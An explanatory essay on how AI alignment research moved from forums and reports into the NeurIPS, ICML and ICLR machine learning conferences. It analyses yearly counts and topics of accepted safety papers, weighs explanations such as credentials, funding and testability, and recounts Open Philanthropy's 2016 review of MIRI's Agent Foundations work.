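# Why AI alignment research moved into machine learning conferences

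## Where alignment work is published and why it might have moved

AI alignment, a part of the wider field of AI safety, is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. In its modern form it grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. For most of the time since then, alignment had little contact with university computer science. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Alignment researchers released their work as reports, unreviewed online papers and web forum posts. From about 2018 they sent more of it to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the conferences where the rest of machine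 learning publishes.

### The three conferences

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) each meet once a year. Their papers are complete, peer-reviewed research articles, and for most authors the conference paper is the final, citable version of the work. The reviewed papers in a conference's proceedings make up its main track.

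The NeurIPS main track has one submission deadline a year, which fell on 6 May in 2026. The main text may fill nine pages, with proofs and experimental details in appendices that reviewers need not read. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not see each other's names. Authors answer the criticisms in writing, the reviewers discuss the paper among themselves, and an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, makes an initial decision with a more senior colleague. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, the conference later publishes the reviews of every accepted paper. NeurIPS planned to notify authors on 24 September, 20 weeks after the deadline. ICLR took 17 weeks for its 2026 conference, from 24 September 2025 to 22 January 2026. A rejected author who wants to try again has to wait for another conference's deadline and then go through another review of similar length.

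NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accept about a quarter of submissions. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 5,290 acceptances from 21,575 main-track submissions, or 24.5%. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661, about 26.6%, and ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525, or 27.4%. These rates somewhat understate the chances of an author who doesn't withdraw. At ICLR, authors withdrew 5,042 papers before a decision, many presumably after seeing poor reviews, and the chairs rejected another 779 for breaking rules. Of the papers that reached a decision, 39% were accepted.

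Conference reviewers do not always know a paper's subject. Submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, from 9,467, and the program chairs wrote that this growth forced them to recruit less experienced reviewers and made decisions noisier. They added that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming. Alignment was such a topic for most of this period, so an early alignment paper could easily be assigned to three or four reviewers who had never read one. ICLR had other reviewing problems in 2026. Its chairs ran software over some 76,000 reviews to find those written entirely by a language model, and they reset reviewers' scores after someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing site and released the names of authors and reviewers.

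Each conference also hosts workshops, which are one-day meetings on narrower subjects organised by outside researchers. The conference vets the organisers' proposals, and each workshop then chooses its own papers. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals for this December. It suggested 29 August as the workshops' submission date and required decisions by 29 September. Many workshops are non-archival, so a paper there does not count as formally published and its authors may submit the same work to a main track. For a researcher from outside machine learning, a workshop is the easiest way into these conferences, because the review is lighter and takes about a month.

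### Why a conference paper works as a credential

In most sciences, a researcher's reputation rests on journal articles, and conferences are places to discuss unfinished work. In computer science, it rests more on conference papers. Bouma-Sims (2021), in *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road*, used archives and interviews with eight computing professors to trace how this happened in the United States. In the 1950s and 1960s, much of the research came from company laboratories, whose staff cared more about presenting at a national meeting than about publishing in a journal. As the field grew, conference proceedings offered page space that journals could not add fast enough. By the late 1980s, reviewed proceedings circulated about as widely as journals, and subfields whose most prestigious outlet was a conference had little reason to switch.

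University rules came to reflect the practice of publishing at conferences. In 1999, the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, told universities in its memo *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* that the field preferred conferences because they were faster, let researchers present to their peers, and provided more reviews per paper. Its advice had changed little by 2025, when *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) described peer-reviewed conferences as computing's primary venue, "on par with or preferred to journals". Departments use this advice in career decisions. At Swarthmore, for example, the *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* require the department to give the 2025 document to the college's tenure committee with each candidate's file. Bouma-Sims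 notes that workshop papers generally carry much less prestige.

Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, argued in Communications of the ACM in 2009 that the main function of computer science conferences had become "rating papers and people", and that hiring committees look first at how many conference papers a candidate has and where they appeared. He also thought that program committees, which settle hard cases by consensus, favor safe technical increments over new research directions. Nearly half the winners of the Gödel Prize, the main award for papers in theoretical computer science, had at first been rejected by the top theory conferences or had never appeared there. If Fortnow was right, early alignment research was poorly suited to these conferences, since much of it consisted of arguments about systems that nobody had built. NeurIPS now lets authors mark a paper as a high-risk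 idea with preliminary results, but it warns them that the bar for such papers is high.

### Preprints, forum posts and an organisation's own site

The nearest substitute for a conference paper is a preprint, a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on the arXiv server, without waiting for review. Posting takes little time once the paper is written, and NeurIPS accepts submissions that are already online as preprints. For many papers, the preprint is the version people read. Adam Gleave, founder of the research non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that researchers have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference opens. However, a preprint comes with no guarantee of feedback, and moderators screen what goes up. Commenters on Krueger (2023), *Publish or perish*, a forum post urging alignment researchers to write for academics, disagreed about how strict the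 moderators are. One thought that a post that already looked like an article could go up in under an hour, while another believed that the moderators would reject anything that hadn't had a good deal of extra work.

Forum posts appear on LessWrong, a discussion site of the rationalist community, or on the AI Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot, where new members must earn the trust of existing ones. Authors get fast, public responses there. A commenter who had left neuroscience to publish on LessWrong called the wait for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". But forum feedback is weaker because readers tend to share the author's assumptions and vocabulary. Another commenter warned that academic reviewers would quickly dismiss some of what passes for progress on the forums as incomplete, or as a repeat of work the author had not heard of. Forum posts also earn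 little credit with academics, some of whom, Krueger wrote, hold LessWrong's regulars in low regard.

An organisation can also publish research on its own website, at any time and at any length. It doesn't need outside approval, though staff may have to approve the work. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff read papers and blog posts before release, and that most of their comments were about how the work would look, not whether it was right. In that employee's experience, this review made publishing on the company's blog slow and restrictive, and the feedback had little scientific use.

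Publishing at a conference is slow and takes time away from research. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. The main tracks of NeurIPS and ICLR tend to take longer, though a preprint removes most of the delay for readers. Researchers also spend weeks learning the style, running the comparisons that reviewers expect and answering their objections. One commenter on Krueger's post guessed that, for some people and projects, getting results into a machine learning conference would halve the rest of their output or worse. When Krueger asked alignment researchers outside universities why they did not publish at such venues, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning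 papers, and that they were too busy.

### Five explanations and what each would lead us to expect

The most obvious possible reason for the move is that conference papers serve as credentials. Universities and many employers judge young researchers by them, and researchers without a doctorate have few other ways to show their ability to strangers.

Funders may also have contributed to the move. Transformer reports that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. A funder of that size can change where people publish by asking grantees for work that outside academics can judge, or by funding university labs, which would send their papers to conferences anyway.

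Alignment work could have moved into machine learning conferences because of company norms, without any outside pressure. Safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind worked beside machine learning researchers who normally published their projects as conference papers, and they may have followed the same practice.

Alignment research became easier to test once language models could follow instructions, deceive a user or exploit a flawed objective. Researchers could then run experiments on questions they had previously argued about. Conference reviewers know how to assess an experiment but are much less sure how to assess an argument about hypothetical machines.

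Finally, some researchers may have wanted to persuade AI developers to change what they build. Conference papers would be a better way to do that if developers read them and ignore forums.

Each explanation, if it were the main cause, should have left a different trace in the record.

| Main cause | Who would submit most | On which topics | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Students and job-seekers; few people in secure posts | Whatever reviewers accept most readily | Steadily, as more newcomers compete; each author slows down after landing a post |
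| Funding | Grantees, above all in university labs | Those the funder names | Within a year or two of a new grant programme or new terms |
| Company norms | Company employees, senior ones included | Methods close to the company's own models | As safety teams grow; less after about 2022, when companies began to restrict publication |
| Testability | Researchers at every career stage and kind of employer | Experimental ones, while conceptual work stays on the forums | Soon after capable models come into wide use, topic by topic |
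| Persuasion | Established alignment researchers with no need of a credential | Problem statements, surveys and benchmarks for others to take up | Early, while most of the field is sceptical |

Some of this evidence fits more than one explanation. A doctoral student on a philanthropic grant who publishes at ICML fits both credentials and funding. Separating the two requires cases where only one pressure is present, such as a grant recipient with no interest in an academic career or a student whom no alignment funder pays. Credentials and testability are hard to separate by timing, because the number of young people seeking work in alignment and the supply of usable models both grew quickly after 2022. Paper topics are a better guide. Students also needed papers in 2019, so if credentials were enough to explain the move, some quantity of conceptual alignment work should have reached the conferences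 before the models improved.

Testability differs from the other four factors because it makes a paper easier to produce but doesn't give an author a reason to write one. An author still has to want the paper for a job, a grant, a colleague's respect or an audience. Testability could therefore be the main cause of the timing while having little to do with anybody's motive. To compare the five factors, it is useful to ask which one's absence would have left the fewest alignment papers at the conferences.

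### Migration and entry

All of this assumes that researchers moved, which a growing number of papers does not establish. Two hypothetical researchers show why. Rosa has written about alignment on the Alignment Forum for three years, then runs an experiment on a language model and sends the paper to ICML. Tomas has published on image recognition at ICML for a decade and has never read the Alignment Forum, then writes a paper for ICML on detecting deception in language models. Both papers add to ICML's total, but only Rosa's is a case of migration, in which a person already working on alignment changes where she publishes. Tomas's is a case of entry, in which a person who already publishes at the conferences takes up an alignment topic.

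Suppose the conference accepted 10 alignment papers in one year and 40 a few years later. If the additional 30 came from alignment researchers who used to post on forums, the alignment community changed its habits, perhaps because its members wanted credentials or hoped to persuade others. If they came from machine learning researchers who used to study other topics, the alignment community may have gone on posting to its forums as before. In that case, grants to university labs and the arrival of testable questions would more likely explain the increase. Students whose first paper is about alignment belong to neither group because they had no earlier publishing habits or research topics to change, although the explanation from credentials relies heavily on them.

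Sorting the 30 papers would require each author's earlier record, and even that can mislead. If Rosa posts a summary of her ICML paper on the forum the same week, she has added an outlet without leaving one. Submission rules have also recently begun to treat the two groups differently. For its 2027 conference, ICLR limits every author to 20 submissions, and those it classes as new to one. This would affect Rosa if she had two papers ready, but not Tomas.

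The growth of the conferences also makes any count harder to interpret. Submissions to NeurIPS grew about 2.3-fold between 2020 and 2025, while the acceptance rate stayed roughly level. If alignment had kept a constant share of the program, the number of alignment papers would have more than doubled without anyone changing outlet or topic.

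## How many safety papers NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have accepted

In 2019, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together accepted nine papers on AI safety. In 2026, ICML and ICLR accepted 999 between them, before NeurIPS had met. Both numbers come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post that classified all 55,794 papers the three conferences had accepted since 2019. The post counts all AI safety papers, not only those on alignment, so its totals include work on topics such as preventing people from misusing models.

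### How the compilers sorted the papers

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it to one of four classes: AI safety, which covers work on the most capable models and on misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities, which covers the rest of machine learning. Each paper gets only one class, so a paper on why chatbots invent facts would probably not count as safety, although some researchers would call it that. The model then sorted the 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics and rated how central safety was to each paper on a seven-point scale.

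The compilers revised their instructions to the model to make its choices fit their own criteria. They also published the instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper, so readers can check individual cases. However, the post does not compare the model's choices with those of human readers, and the compilers acknowledge that the line between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy.

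The dataset is close to complete. It holds 11,979 papers for 2026, and ICLR and ICML report accepting 11,907 that year.

### The yearly count

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety's share | Safety papers at the 2019 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 9 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 12 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 16 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 17 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 22 |
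| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 30 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 41 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 40 |

Of these 2,328 papers, 2,113 (91%) date from 2024 to 2026, and only 114 date from 2019 to 2022. If alignment researchers began sending more work to the conferences around 2018, this had little effect on the conference programs for about five years.

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026. Part of the increase came from the growth of the conferences, which accepted 4.4 times as many papers overall. Safety's share of accepted papers also rose 25-fold. If that share had stayed at its 2019 level, ICLR and ICML would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999.

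The 4.4-fold figure understates how much the conferences grew because the 2019 total covers all three and the 2026 total leaves out NeurIPS. NeurIPS accepted 1,427 papers in 2019, according to Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics*, a tally of the conference's submissions and acceptances since 1987. Without those papers, the 2019 total is 1,274, so ICLR and ICML together grew about 9.4-fold.

NeurIPS 2026 accepted 7,899 of 30,709 main-track submissions, according to *投稿破 3 万、OpenAI 帮审稿* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site NetEase. Submissions were up 42% on the year before. These totals do not separate out safety papers, but the 2026 classification found similar shares at all three conferences. If NeurIPS matches the 8.3% of the other two, it would add about 660 safety papers and bring the year's total to roughly 1,660. That would be about 184 times the 2019 number, because accepted papers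 grew 7.4-fold and the safety share would have grown by the same 25-fold. NeurIPS also accepted 970 papers in a separate track for evaluations and datasets, and some of those probably concern safety too.

All these multiples are fragile because they start from only nine papers in 2019. With two more or two fewer papers that year, the rise to 2026 would be 91-fold or 143-fold. From 2020, when there were 26 safety papers, to 2026, safety's share of accepted papers rose about 12-fold, still much more than the 3.3-fold growth in the total number accepted.

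The share barely moved between 2020 and 2022. It then rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024, the steepest rise since the count passed its first handful of papers. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The deadline for ICLR 2023 had already passed, and the one for ICML 2023 was in January, so 2024 was the first year in which authors at all three conferences had had time to run experiments on chat models. This timing fits the testability explanation, but timing alone can't rule out the credentials explanation.

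### Which topics the papers cover

| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
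| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% |

Interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming account for 73% of the papers. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Alignment training is a set of methods for teaching a model to behave as its developers intend. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail, and red-teaming is attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Most research on each topic consists of experiments on existing models.

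Conceptual work is rare. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents and their goals, accounts for 27 papers in eight years. Policy, governance, strategy and forecasting bring the total to 61, or 2.6% of the safety papers. This rarity also fits the testability explanation.

Testability does not explain the whole pattern. Control research, which develops ways to keep a model from doing harm even if the model is trying to, has only nine papers. Research on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it, has five. Both kinds of research are experimental, but they are also young and were started by a few organisations, so their small numbers may reflect where those organisations choose to publish.

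The counts for the small categories may also be too low because the classifier assigns each paper only one topic. If a team trains a model to deceive its users and then searches the network for signs of deception, the classifier could reasonably file the paper under model organisms, scheming or interpretability.

Adversarial robustness was the largest area among the accepted safety papers from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on scheming, monitoring and dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with something like a cyberattack, started from almost nothing. The early lead of adversarial robustness matters for the distinction between migration and entry because machine learning researchers were already publishing on it at these conferences for their own reasons. A robustness paper from 2021 may have had nothing to do with the alignment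 community.

### Papers with a safety organisation behind them

The compilers also tried to identify who was behind each paper by searching its opening page and acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked each match to separate author affiliations and thanks for support from passing mentions. About 600 of some 2,300 papers had a confirmed link. Google DeepMind had staff on 107 papers, the training programme MATS led 48, and authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120.

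In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a name on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. (The compilers could not retrieve the other 45 papers from 2026 because their titles had changed.) The number of linked papers rose 30-fold, while the number of unlinked papers rose from four to 804, which accounts for 85% of the total increase.

The compilers describe the safety ecosystem's share as "slightly shrinking", but it seems to have fallen more sharply, judging by their totals. If about 600 papers had a link to the ecosystem and 150 of them date from 2026, roughly 450 date from 2019 to 2025, or about a third of the safety papers from those years. The share in 2026 was less than a sixth.

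Errors in the search could not reverse this result. The compilers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 150 to about 167. Even if all 45 missing papers also had a link, the 2026 share would be 21%.

The link is only a rough guide to migration and entry. Rosa, the hypothetical forum writer who sends a paper to ICML, would be among the 150 if MATS or a funder on the list supported her, and among the 804 if she worked independently. Tomas, the image-recognition researcher who starts studying deception, would normally be among the 804, but he would be among the 150 if he worked at Google DeepMind, even though he had published at ICML for a decade. The 804 must also include many students whose first paper happened to be about safety.

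Even so, migration probably does not explain most of the growth. If it did, most of the 804 papers would have to come from established alignment researchers with no visible connection to any organisation, programme or funder on the list. That is unlikely, because the list is meant to cover the places that employ, train and fund such people. Most of the new papers probably come from machine learning researchers who took up safety topics and from newcomers.

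Some migration probably happened as well. If the linked papers had grown only as fast as the two-conference total, there would have been about 22 in 2026 instead of 150. The organisations on the list have either grown much faster than the conferences or begun sending them more of their work. The paper counts don't distinguish between these possibilities because they leave out what the same people published elsewhere.

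### A fall in conference papers in 2020

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel had recorded some of that other work in an earlier bibliography of research on the safety of transformative AI (AI with very large effects on society). They asked 17 organisations with an explicit safety focus for lists of their research, and added references from review articles. The organisations included DeepMind, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. For 2016 to 2020, they tried to include all the work in traditional formats, such as conference papers, journal articles, preprints and reports. That part of the bibliography has about 360 items.

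Riedel and Deibel were surprised to find that technical safety papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Most of the drop was in conference papers. The drop occurred at the largest contributors, CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so it was not the result of one group changing its habits. When Riedel and Deibel included blog and forum posts, the total rose from 125 to 161. On these figures, established safety organisations were publishing less at conferences and more on the web two years after the move to conferences had supposedly begun.

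Riedel and Deibel considered several explanations for the fall and found none convincing. The pandemic could have disrupted research, but conference papers on strategy and governance increased in the same year. Their records for 2020 were probably incomplete, because organisations learn late about their own staff's papers and review articles miss papers that appear after they are written. That should have lowered the count of strategy and governance papers too, but it did not. The fall was even harder to explain because their dating rule should have inflated the count for the most recent year. They dated a preprint to the year it first appeared, but moved it to the year of formal publication once it was published.

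Riedel and Deibel also thought the change might be real. Researchers may have moved from technical work to strategy, from papers to blog posts, or from safety organisations to other sources of support. They concluded that their data gave no strong evidence for any of these shifts. They had gathered blog posts haphazardly, and a typical post is a smaller piece of work than a paper.

Riedel and Deibel's totals give some support to the idea that technical work was spreading beyond the safety organisations. Across all organisations, technical papers fell only from 92 in 2019 to 82 in 2020. Excluding the 17 organisations' papers leaves 19 in 2019 and 32 in 2020. These numbers are rough because Riedel and Deibel did not try to find every paper by outsiders, but the 2026 classification also shows an increase, from nine safety papers at the three conferences in 2019 to 26 in 2020.

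The two datasets agree less well for 2019. If conference papers made up most of a 23-paper fall, the 17 organisations must have had at least 12 technical conference papers that year. The later classification includes only nine safety papers by anyone in 2019. Some of the 12 may have appeared at other conferences, but the gap suggests that the language model missed some early alignment work, possibly because abstracts written in 2019 did not use the vocabulary that now marks a paper as safety research.

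### How the definition of safety changes the count

Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if concern about transformative AI had motivated it and it probably would not have been written otherwise. This excludes most research on adversarial examples, which many people study for near-term reasons.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, objected in the comments that the resulting list favored organisations known for safety. It included AugMix, a method by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues for making image classifiers more robust, but left out a paper on common image corruptions from the same year, with the same first author and four times as many citations. Steinhardt wrote that the main difference was AugMix's co-authors from DeepMind. He thought this bias was particularly hard on junior doctoral students.

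Riedel replied that searching by organisation was the only practical way to find papers, and that the Hendrycks papers were borderline and a stricter review might remove them. Steinhardt answered that the same standard would remove about half of the DeepMind papers, and Riedel agreed that most of those should be removed too.

Steinhardt also asked how the test would apply to verification, the attempt to prove that no input within set limits can fool a network. If a small group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on verification and academics had ignored it, Steinhardt expected that the group's papers would have qualified. Instead, early papers by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, and by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues, showed promising approaches that many academics then followed. That success made verification look like ordinary machine learning, so the papers seemed not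 to qualify. Riedel replied that the hypothetical papers from the institute should not have qualified either.

Steinhardt's example shows how defining safety papers by motive can undercount alignment research's move into machine learning conferences. Such a definition tends to exclude a topic once the wider field adopts it, so the count misses some of the cases in which alignment researchers persuaded others.

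The 2026 classification avoids this problem because it relies on titles and abstracts, but it may include papers with little bearing on the risks that worry alignment researchers. The compilers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk but gave up because language models judged it poorly. The treatment of adversarial robustness has a particularly large effect on the early years. If the model had included 50 more robustness papers in 2019 and 50 more in 2026, safety's share would have risen from 2.2% to 8.8%, a four-fold increase instead of 25-fold, though the absolute increase would still be 990 papers. The multiples therefore depend heavily on which borderline papers are counted, but the surge since 2023 is too large to come from a few dozen of them.

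Data from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, also show slower growth under a broader definition of safety research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 safety-related articles appeared across all outlets between 2018 and 2023, and that output grew 312%, or roughly four-fold. The narrower count at the three conferences rose 11-fold between 2019 and 2023. ETO trained its own classifier to catch anything commonly linked to safety or security, and it produces some false positives. Even under this broad definition, safety made up only about 2% of AI research.

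### What a count of accepted papers leaves out

The classification includes only accepted papers, so it doesn't show how many safety papers were submitted. Authors could have started submitting alignment papers well before 2024 and had most of them rejected. NeurIPS accepted 21% of submissions in 2019, according to Paper Copilot. At that rate, nine accepted safety papers imply about 43 submissions across the three conferences. At a 5% acceptance rate, they would imply 180.

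A change in reviewers' attitudes could explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it. If the acceptance rate for safety papers had climbed from 5% to 27%, about the current rate for all papers, safety's share would have grown a little over fivefold. Growth in submissions would have to account for the rest of the 25-fold increase.

The classification also omits workshop papers, preprints, reports and forum posts, where its compilers believe much safety research appears. They suggest extending the analysis to preprints and to posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Matching those posts to conference papers by the same people would show whether alignment researchers switched to conferences or added them to the outlets they already used.

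## Open Philanthropy's reviews of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Paper counts show where alignment research appeared, but not why. Funders may have influenced the move to conferences by preferring work that academics could judge. Open Philanthropy's dealings with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's non-profit, are a good place to look for this influence because MIRI worked outside universities and published little at conferences, and Open Philanthropy explained its first two grants to MIRI at unusual length.

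In 2016, MIRI had an annual budget of about $2 million. It had turned to full-time technical research only in 2013, and most of that research was part of its Agent Foundations agenda. Open Philanthropy found this work especially hard to evaluate because much of it fell outside any academic subfield and few people had the background to judge it. Open Philanthropy therefore organised its own peer review.

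### Five results and twelve reviewers

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Four concerned logical uncertainty. Nobody can calculate the 10^100th digit of pi, but the digit is fixed, so ordinary probability theory gives the statement "it is a 7" a probability of either 0 or 1, though a sensible person would say about one in ten. MIRI wanted a theory that produces such answers while respecting the logical links between statements. For example, the probabilities of the ten possible digits should add up to 1.

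The remaining paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. Suppose a program may replace itself only with a version it has proved safe, and the new version must follow the same rule. The first program then has to rely on proofs made by a system much like its own. Gödel's incompleteness theorems seem to rule this out, because a powerful consistent logic cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that avoids this problem by making slightly stronger mathematical assumptions at each level, for as many levels as the user chooses.

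Only this last paper had appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, a specialist meeting on theorem-proving software. Two of the others were preprints, one was an unfinished draft, and MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, a method called logical induction.

Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisors to read MIRI's written work: Paul Christiano of Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. MIRI wanted its work on logical induction kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, assessed it. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its agenda mattered for safety.

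Open Philanthropy asked its outside reviewers and its advisors to judge different things, as it explained in an email to MIRI that Soares (2016) reprinted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. The outside reviewers were to judge the reasoning, novelty and difficulty of the results, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. The advisors were to judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda on its own terms, and the extent to which further work of this kind would reduce the risks from AI.

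Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to estimate each paper's difficulty in working time, such as a month for a graduate student in their department. The answers, which appear in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), varied widely. The reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper guessed that about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately. One reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", a preprint on predicting computations whose results arrive later and later, thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". A second reviewer estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and pointed out gaps in MIRI's proof.

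Reviewers of the other preprint, "Inductive Coherence", accepted its mathematics but saw little reason to care about it. One complained that the algorithm's running time grew doubly exponentially and that MIRI had not justified the properties it wanted probabilities to have. The other asked for a natural example in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not.

Open Philanthropy summed up its advisors' view by comparing all the work reviewed to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a student with a supervisor would achieve substantially more. The comparison is a poor measure of MIRI's work overall because it covers a small sample, which Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to tilt towards newer staff.

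The advisors also doubted that the research would help, and agreed that it was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. One advisor called Fallenstein and Kumar's paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it less promising than usual for safety because they expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb more than on proofs. Good standing with academics could therefore reassure the funder about the quality of MIRI's research without showing that it was relevant.

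### MIRI's predictions and its reply

Before the reviews began, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, gave odds on what the outside reviewers would think.

| Work | Status in 2016 | Soares's odds of good / middling / bad | Reviewers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL (Fallenstein and Kumar) | Conference paper | 10% / 65% / 25% | Novel work that few people could do |
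| Inductive Coherence | Preprint | 20% / 60% / 20% | Correct, but of limited interest |
| Asymptotic Convergence | Preprint | 8% / 57% / 35% | Easy to derive, with gaps in the proof |
| Optimal Predictors | Unfinished draft | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed |

Soares was about right on the two preprints and too pessimistic about the conference paper. MIRI had also warned that, even if it had made substantial progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If so, the negative reviews were only weak evidence against the research, but Open Philanthropy could also learn little from experts unless they first spent a long time talking to MIRI. The funder saw no compelling alternative to the reviews.

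Yudkowsky's comments before the review explain part of the gap. He expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have simple cores that would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem. He saw a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused. The funder's question about difficulty, a natural one for academics, would therefore lead reviewers to give low marks to the results he valued most.

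Soares disagreed with the reviewers more about aims than about mathematics. When one reviewer objected to exponential running time, Soares answered that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. Earlier theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all, so a very slow method counted as progress. One advisor had cited double Q-learning as an example of good research in the area. It corrects a learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well its actions will turn out. Soares thought such work was worthwhile but expected ordinary machine learning researchers to do it anyway. MIRI chose problems partly because academics would not work on them, which made academics less likely to welcome the answers.

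The papers' academic style may also have hidden the reasons for the work. An advisor found "Inductive Coherence" significantly better written than the average conference submission they reviewed, but noted that it did not discuss safety. Soares believed that Fallenstein and Kumar's paper left out the AI motivation entirely. A paper written for logicians could win their respect without helping a funder judge whether it reduced the risk from AI.

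MIRI (2016) called the reviews generally negative and the criticisms reasonable. It disagreed that the two preprints were unimportant, because trying to combine their methods had led to logical induction. Soares also conceded that the faulty proof was "a bit lax" and pointed to clarifications that a colleague had since written.

The argument continued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Under a fundraising post by MIRI, a critic noted that the review had included two people who had worked with MIRI before, and that Dewey had remained unconvinced after 100 hours. The critic thought the simpler explanation was that the research was not very good. Soares accepted some of the blame for the misunderstandings. A summary Dewey wrote halfway through showed that many of Soares's explanations had not got across.

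MIRI staff also said that Open Philanthropy had left out the one submission designed for academic publication, a game theory paper that appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2016. Soares had put the chance of a good verdict on it above 40%. Open Philanthropy made its selection partly to avoid work on which Christiano had collaborated, and he had co-written an earlier paper on the same idea. Even so, a funder that mainly wanted conference papers is unlikely to have left this one out.

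### The grant of $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year defensible. Funding at $1.5 million a year for two years would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy settled on $500,000 for one year, citing its doubts about Agent Foundations as the main reason for not giving more.

Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the papers. MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values in depth as early as 2001, when few others were interested. It had helped other researchers and organisations get started, and its staff had given a lot of time to the review. Open Philanthropy was also unsure of its verdict, and thought it was worth risking some money on an approach that traditional funders would probably ignore.

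Open Philanthropy's reservations included MIRI's distance from academia. MIRI's staff had limited contact with university researchers and, with one recent exception, very little practical experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's manner had sometimes made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, but it did not tell MIRI to publish at conferences. To renew the grant after two years, it would probably need a stronger, more easily evaluated case for the research, impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

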